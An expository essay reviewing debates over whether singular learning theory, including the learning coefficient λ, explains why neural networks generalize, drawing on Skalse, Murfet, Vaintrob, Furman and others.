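The formula $\lambda/n$ gives the expected test error of an ideal Bayesian learner, but researchers disagree about how much this explains about real networks. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that it does not explain why they generalize. Joar Skalse had worked on the problem before, as a co-author of the comparison of SGD with Bayesian sampling by Mingard and colleagues. In the comments, Daniel Murfet accepted much of the criticism and separated two questions:

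- How can a model with a huge number of parameters generalize at all, when classical criteria such as the Bayesian information criterion penalize every parameter?
- Why do neural networks in particular generalize well on the data people train them on?

Murfet thinks the theory comes close to explaining how huge models can generalize. The classical penalty on every parameter assumes a regular model, and the penalty for a singular model can be far smaller. He listed three questions that would still need a proper mathematical treatment: whether the large-sample limit is appropriate, how the Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD, and whether the condition of relatively finite variance holds in practice.

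He did not think the theory explains why neural networks do well on natural data, but he argued that it makes the question more precise. For a single parameter setting drawn from the posterior, the expected test loss is about

$$L_0 + \frac{\lambda + \nu}{n}$$

where $L_0$ is the lowest loss the network can reach and $\nu$ is the singular fluctuation. One can then ask why all three quantities are low for neural networks on natural data. Murfet said he did not know much about this. The known results for tanh and deep linear networks and the bounds for shallow ReLU networks don't settle it, and nobody has identified what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes data "natural". Skalse agreed that the reduction was relevant and non-trivial.

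People have sometimes confused the two questions. Murfet had met people at a workshop in Berkeley who believed the theory had already explained why networks generalize in practice, and he called Skalse's complaint about how its supporters presented it fair. The confusion persists in FAR.AI's summary of a September 2025 talk by Jesse Hoogland, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, which states that the theory explains why neural networks generalize through degeneracy in the loss landscape. Murfet's answer supports only the weaker claim that degeneracy makes good generalization possible in very large models.

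### A polynomial with fifteen parameters

Skalse's main example is a model that learns polynomials of degree four, but with more parameters than it needs:

$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3\,x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6\,x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}\,x^3 + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}\,x^4$$

Suppose the only data point is $x = 1$, $y = 1$. The functions $f(x) = 1$ and $f(x) = x^4$ both fit it exactly, but most people would guess the constant. Skalse argued that $x^4$ has the lower $\lambda$, because more changes to the parameters leave that function unchanged, so the learner would favour the less plausible answer. The same thing should happen with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

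Calculating $\lambda$ does not support this. If the single point is the whole data distribution, the loss depends only on $f(1)$. Changing $\theta_1$ always changes $f(1)$ at the same rate, so $\lambda = 1/2$ at every exact fit. If the data cover five or more values of $x$, the loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient contributes $1/2$, whether it is a single parameter or a product, so $\lambda = 5/2$ whichever polynomial is true. Murfet had said he wasn't sure which function had the lower $\lambda$, and another commenter thought it was the constant.

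The example is still useful because it separates Murfet's two questions. An ordinary polynomial with one parameter for each coefficient also has $\lambda = 5/2$, so the theory explains why the ten extra parameters don't increase the expected error when there is enough data. That error is $2.5/n$, whereas a regular model with 15 parameters would have $7.5/n$. But the theory gives no reason to expect the model to predict a constant from one data point.

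That guess depends on the prior and on how the parameters enter the function. If every parameter has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the constant term is within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. The coefficient of $x^4$ is that close to zero about 60% of the time, because it is a product of five parameters and such products are usually small. So the learner favors the constant over $x^4$. If the two are swapped, so that the constant term is the product of five parameters and the coefficient of $x^4$ is a single parameter, the learner favors $x^4$ instead, even though the model can express the same functions and every $\lambda$ is unchanged.

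Skalse's example fails, but in a way that supports the conclusion. The prior and the parameterization determine which function the learner guesses, and in this model $\lambda$ has no effect. In other models, as Murfet granted, an implausible function does have the lower $\lambda$. Lau and colleagues' model with a lookup table is one example.

### The prior and the parameterization

Skalse's general argument is that singular learning theory cannot explain generalization because it abstracts away from the sources of a learner's inductive bias, meaning the learner's preference among functions that fit the data equally well. For a Bayesian learner, these sources are the prior over parameters and the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each parameter setting. On this view, the $\lambda/n$ result shows only that the learner will do well if the world resembles its implicit prior.

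Foré objected to the last step, arguing that the theory does take the prior and the parameter-function map into account, since one cannot calculate $\lambda$ without them. He pointed out that Skalse's own example relies on this, because its unusual behaviour is supposed to come from its unusual parameterization. He suggested that the real complaint was that the theory does not currently provide something deep learning researchers want to know.

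The learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends on the map from parameters to functions, but Watanabe's theorems hold for any map that satisfies their conditions, so they cannot identify which maps generalize well. $\lambda$ also depends only weakly on the prior. Any two priors that are positive and smooth near the best parameters give the same $\lambda$, yet generalization in the polynomial model depended on differences between priors that do not change $\lambda$.

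Murfet's own reply was about what complexity means. Skalse had in mind something like Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. The learning coefficient measures how much information it takes to refine a parameter setting that is already almost right. Murfet thinks the two are related but different. A function with a short program could take a lot of information to refine in a particular model, and a learner using that model would avoid that function.

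Supporters of the theory also called the polynomial example pathological, and one of them explained why. Every parameter setting of the polynomial has much the same symmetries, which fits with $\lambda$ being $5/2$ everywhere, but some symmetries of a neural network exist only where the function is simple. For example, the output of a ReLU network with one input is a series of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the breakpoint between them no longer affects the function, and it can slide along the line until it meets the next breakpoint. A function with fewer bends leaves more breakpoints free to move, and so has more degeneracy.

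Another commenter made a similar argument about width. If a network with three hidden units generates the data and the learner has four, the learner can fit the data in many ways, for instance by dividing one unit's work between two. It loses this freedom if the data need all four units. The exact results for tanh networks agree, since redundant units add much less to $\lambda$ than necessary ones. This is the most promising way to explain why networks do well on natural data. But as Skalse replied, it assumes that small networks are a good match for the process that generates the data, and much of the explanation depends on that assumption.

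Skalse preferred to explain generalization by a bias toward simple functions. If one chooses a network's parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function falls roughly exponentially with the function's complexity. To a first approximation, SGD draws at random from the parameters that fit the training data, so it will probably find a simple function. Skalse assumes that the functions people want to learn are mostly simple too. Similarly, *The RLCT =λ first-order term for in-distribution generalization error* attributes the classical penalty on parameters to a badly chosen prior, one that treats exponentially many hypotheses as about equally likely. A better prior would give a simple hypothesis a share of the probability that does not vanish as one adds more complicated hypotheses.

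This alternative has a gap of its own. Let $K(f)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program for $f$, and let $K(m)$ be the length of the shortest description of the parameter-function map $m$. If $P(f)$ is the probability of drawing $f$ at random, then to within a constant factor

$$P(f) \le 2^{\,K(m) - K(f)}$$

because naming the map and then the region of parameter space is one way of describing $f$. So any map with a short description must give complex functions a low probability. That includes polynomial fitting, which Skalse uses as the example of a method that generalizes badly. (The contrast is also less sharp than it seems, because a commenter noted that adding many more high-degree terms often improves polynomial fits.) The bound is only an upper limit, and a map can give low probability to useful simple functions as well. To explain the success of neural networks, one would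 have to show that they do this less than other models, and neither Skalse's account nor the learning coefficient does so.

By the end of the exchange, Skalse and Murfet had little technical disagreement left. Skalse described the polynomial example as artificial and cherry-picked, thought that a low $\lambda$ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, and expected the theory to help explain phase transitions and perhaps grokking. Murfet agreed that the theory gives no deep reason why neural networks in particular succeed. He thought its value lay in studying phase transitions and emergent structure, which might eventually help explain generalization.

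### How much data is enough

Skalse's second objection, which was not resolved, is that generalization is mysterious only when there is little data relative to what the model can express. With unlimited data, classical theory already guarantees that a model of finite capacity will do about as well as it can. So a theorem about the limit of large $n$ may explain something that was not very puzzling.

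The dispute resumed in the spring of 2026, in the comments on an essay titled *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. A reader asked whether singular learning theory had already explained why SGD on very large networks generalizes. Even a defender of the theory said it hadn't, because Bayesian learning is not SGD and showing that generalization is possible does not explain why it happens. Another participant added that the theory keeps the network fixed while the number of examples grows, which is the opposite of having more parameters than data. That critic guessed that networks usually start to generalize correctly well before $n$ is large enough for the $\lambda \log n$ term to outweigh the terms the formula neglects.

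In a large network, the neglected terms could outweigh the differences in $\lambda\log n$. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the free energy contains $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n + \tfrac{1}{2}\log h$. The first part goes into $\lambda\log n$ and the second into the constant. Suppose two solutions fit the data equally well and both constrain about a million directions. Solution A has a $\lambda$ higher by 10,000, but its loss has half the curvature in each direction. The lower curvature reduces A's free energy by about 347,000 relative to B's, so B has the lower total only when $10{,}000 \log n$ exceeds 347,000, at about $10^{15}$ examples. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the theory rules them out. Volume measurements by Scherlis and Belrose suggest that such cases may be real, since the difference they found between a normal and a poisoned network seemed to come from the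 constant.

The same critic argued that the parameters computing a given function don't usually form a small region around one point, especially in very large networks. Skalse had made the related point that when valleys of low loss cross, the posterior concentrates at the crossing in the limit, but this can take an absurd amount of data. The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ on the square between −1 and 1 has two such valleys, one along each axis. Every point on them has $\lambda = 1/2$, and the posterior concentrates at the origin only because the multiplicity is higher there. The small square around the origin where both parameters are below 0.1 in absolute value contains about 42% of the low-loss area at a loss tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The tolerance would have to be about $10^{-39}$ for it to contain 90%.

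A defender replied that it is misleading to call this a theory of the infinite limit. Much of its mathematics deals with the difference between the training loss on a finite sample and the population loss, and it is interesting because the geometry of the population loss governs behaviour at finite $n$. Scientists use asymptotic expansions throughout applied mathematics without knowing in advance where they stop working, and they find out by experiment. Murfet had taken the same position in 2023, calling the validity of the asymptotics an empirical question. He noted that the formula had worked surprisingly well with few examples in the toy autoencoder of Chen and colleagues, but left open whether it would be useful for large language models.

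The critic agreed that the crux was the relative size of the terms, but thought they could also be estimated by theory, at least in some cases. The critic also described a kind of learning where $\lambda$ doesn't help predict which function is learned. The learner starts from its prior and keeps every parameter setting whose outputs are close enough to the training answers. Small changes to a setting inside this region don't affect whether it is kept, so every setting inside it has $\lambda = 0$. The total volume for each function then determines which function is most likely.

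The experiments described so far don't settle the question. The autoencoder experiment is good evidence for the formula, but the network has only 18 parameters, and even there the prior's contribution moved the predicted switch considerably. For the two-layer language model, a transition was predicted far too early, and the cause could be SGD, poor estimates of $\lambda$ or the neglected terms. A better test would repeat the autoencoder experiment with steadily larger networks, as long as one can still sample the posterior, and record how the neglected terms grow.

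### When the singularity is only approximate

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts that singular learning theory's prediction for a Bayesian learner is correct for any fixed network, given enough data. But he worries that the amount of data needed might be exponential in the number of parameters, and that the prediction requires the singularity to be exact. If a network only approximates the true function, or if its weights only nearly cancel, the population loss may have no interesting singularity.

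The one-parameter loss $w^4$ has $\lambda = 1/4$. Adding a small quadratic term to get $w^4 + 0.01w^2$ changes $\lambda$ to 1/2, because the quadratic term is larger close enough to zero. Yet at tolerances well above $10^{-4}$, the volume still shrinks as if $\lambda$ were 1/4, so a learner with a thousand examples would behave more like the singular model. The approximate singularity is useful here, but relying on it requires checking the scale, and the theorem can't be used for that because it describes only the limit, where $\lambda$ is 1/2.

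Vaintrob gives two cases in which he thinks no nearby singular model works. In one, a network learns modular addition with squared error. A mean-field analysis, which describes a network by the distribution of its neurons' weights, predicts that each neuron's weights behave like a separate draw from one fixed distribution, and experiments confirm this. The leading part of the free energy then comes from an integral over that distribution rather than from a region around any single singularity, and the resulting number need not be rational, whereas $\lambda$ must be.

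The other case is the approximation of a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones, a common way to reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts in each of its main directions. The theory is suited to matrices in which some singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, most of them fall off gradually, with the $i$th roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$ for an $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. With 1,000 singular values and $\alpha = 0.4$, the 500th and 501st differ by less than 0.1%, so there is no natural point beyond which to treat them as zero. Setting the smaller half to zero would remove about a sixth of the sum of their squares. According to Vaintrob, the singular approximation gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong in this case. He acknowledges that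 factoring one matrix may be a poor model of how a whole network learns.

He praises the work on susceptibilities by Baker and colleagues, and his own work with Nina Panickssery found that LLC estimates tracked the complexity of what networks had learned in modular addition. But he interprets these results as measurements of thermodynamic quantities, such as free energy and heat capacity, which are well defined whether or not a singularity controls them. This interpretation seems right for most of the evidence from large models. In Pythia-1B, for example, Ji and colleagues found that the count of constrained directions kept growing instead of levelling off, as one would expect if no exact singularity were in range. An LLC estimate can still usefully summarize the loss at some scale even if it does not estimate $\lambda$.

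Vaintrob also admits that his argument is not strong by itself, because approximations often work far better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest. He wants people to ask in which problems and at what scales a singular model describes learning, instead of assuming that it does.

### Data unlike the training set

The results so far apply only to new examples from the training distribution. If the new data come from a different distribution, $\lambda/n$ gives no guarantee, however many examples the network has seen. For example, a Bayesian learner with plenty of data will do well on ordinary test examples whichever of the two parenthesis rules studied by Wang and Murfet it favours, but on the omitted sequences one rule is always right and the other always wrong.

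What matters in such cases is which solution the learner has found. Suppose the posterior divides into regions with probabilities $\pi_k$, and let $L'(w_k)$ be the loss of the best parameter in region $k$ on the new distribution. If each region is narrow, the expected loss of a parameter setting drawn from the posterior is about

$$\sum_k \pi_k\, L'(w_k)$$

The theory can help estimate the probabilities $\pi_k$ through the free energy on the training data. It gives no information about $L'(w_k)$, because $\lambda$ describes the loss near $w_k$ on the training distribution. Predicting $L'(w_k)$ without testing on the new data requires knowing how the network works. For example, someone who knows that a network only counts parentheses can predict its mistakes on untested sequences.

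A connection between circuits and the theory would be most valuable for predicting behavior outside the training distribution, where the practical stakes are also highest. For new data from the training distribution, a held-out test set already gives a good estimate of the error without $\lambda$. But if the cheese was always in the corner during training, such a test set would not reveal that a mouse runs to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

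A low $\lambda$ is not a reliable sign that a network will do well in new situations. The parentheses experiments changed which rule the networks learned, but the favoured rule was not always the intended one. When Carroll and colleagues trained regression transformers on very few tasks, the solution with the lower LLC was the one that failed on new tasks. If degeneracy selects the simplest solution relative to the architecture and the training data, that solution will do well in new situations only if they follow the same simple rule.

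### Networks as programs

One proposed explanation for why natural data suit neural networks is based on circuits. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) suggests that deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. Zach Furman, who helped develop the LLC estimator, considers this idea common among researchers but seldom written down in full.

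The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It would eventually learn any pattern that a computer can generate, but no computer can carry it out exactly, and even the approximations are far too slow to be practical. Furman hypothesizes that gradient descent reaches similar solutions by a very different method.

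His clearest example is the algorithm that small transformers learn when they grok modular addition. The network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(\omega a)$ and $\sin(\omega a)$ for a few frequencies $\omega$, each a multiple of $2\pi/p$, so that the numbers lie around a circle. It then combines the two inputs with the identity

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

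and a similar one for the sine. The score for each possible answer $c$ is a sum of terms of the form $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$. At the correct answer every term equals 1. At wrong answers the terms for different frequencies tend to cancel. Researchers can find each step in the weights and check it by ablation, and this structure appears at about the same time as the network begins to generalize.

Furman's other main example is InceptionV1, a network trained to classify photographs. Olah and colleagues found that it has a dog-head detector that takes input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, while its simple edge detectors help it recognize many different objects. We would not expect a lookup table to share parts in this way.

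Furman cautions that the examples show only that networks can learn solutions made of parts, and that such solutions have accompanied generalization in some cases. They do not establish that this always happens, that training consistently favours simple programs, or why gradient descent would find them efficiently. The examples are also subject to a selection effect, because researchers report the mechanisms they manage to understand. The bracket circuit in Pythia-1B accounts for only part of the model's behaviour, and nobody knows whether the rest is equally orderly.

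If the hypothesis is right, it suggests an answer to Murfet's question about natural data. The processes that generate such data have short descriptions made of reusable parts, but the answer also requires networks to have a low $\lambda$ for functions of that kind, which has not been established. Furman hopes that singular learning theory will help to make the hypothesis precise, but in general a short program need not have a low learning coefficient, as the lookup-table model shows. Researchers could test for a connection by building networks that implement known programs of different lengths and comparing their coefficients within the same architecture. A strong relationship between program length and learning coefficient would partly supply what Skalse says the theory lacks, a reason to expect that degenerate solutions are also plausible ones.

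### A place among other theories

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is already emerging and will resemble physics. Their evidence comes from five areas: simple networks whose training can be solved exactly, limits such as infinite width, empirical laws such as the one relating loss to compute, theories of training settings such as the learning rate, and behaviours that recur across many kinds of network.

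Singular learning theory does not appear among the examples in the overview of learning mechanics. The overview treats statistical approaches as a separate perspective on deep learning, and a theory built on Bayesian posteriors fits most naturally among them. Learning mechanics starts from the training process and predicts how it will unfold, whereas singular learning theory starts from the posterior, and its supporters still have to establish how training relates to it. The two overlap in places, because deep linear networks are a standard test case for both.

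Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to support each other, as physics and biology do. Researchers in developmental interpretability try to work where the two fields meet, using the same quantities to describe both the statistics of training and the parts of the trained network. By Simon and colleagues' criteria, developmental interpretability would need to make quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable experiments confirm, and to state where it stops working. Supporters and critics have not yet agreed on those limits, as the dispute over finite data shows.

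*Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical response to Simon and colleagues, reports that people who build AI systems, academic researchers and most of the independent AI safety community doubt that any such theory will succeed. A few days later, the same writer took a softer view in the essay that started the spring debate. According to the essay, a full theory must explain why SGD on very large networks generalizes, why particular architectures work, and which features a network will learn. The writer thinks all three tasks are far from done, but now recommends mean-field theory and the related Tensor Programs work to mathematically minded newcomers, instead of earlier suggestions that included singular learning theory.

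In one infinite-width limit, each weight moves so little during training that the network learns no new features. Mean-field theory scales the network differently, so that the weights move substantially and features can form. Greg Yang extended this kind of analysis to deep networks and derived a rule for adjusting the training settings as a network gets wider, which lets engineers tune a small network and use the same settings on a large one. Singular learning theory has no practical application as widely used. According to the essay, though, the mean-field work does not solve the puzzle of the random labels either, because it addresses different questions.
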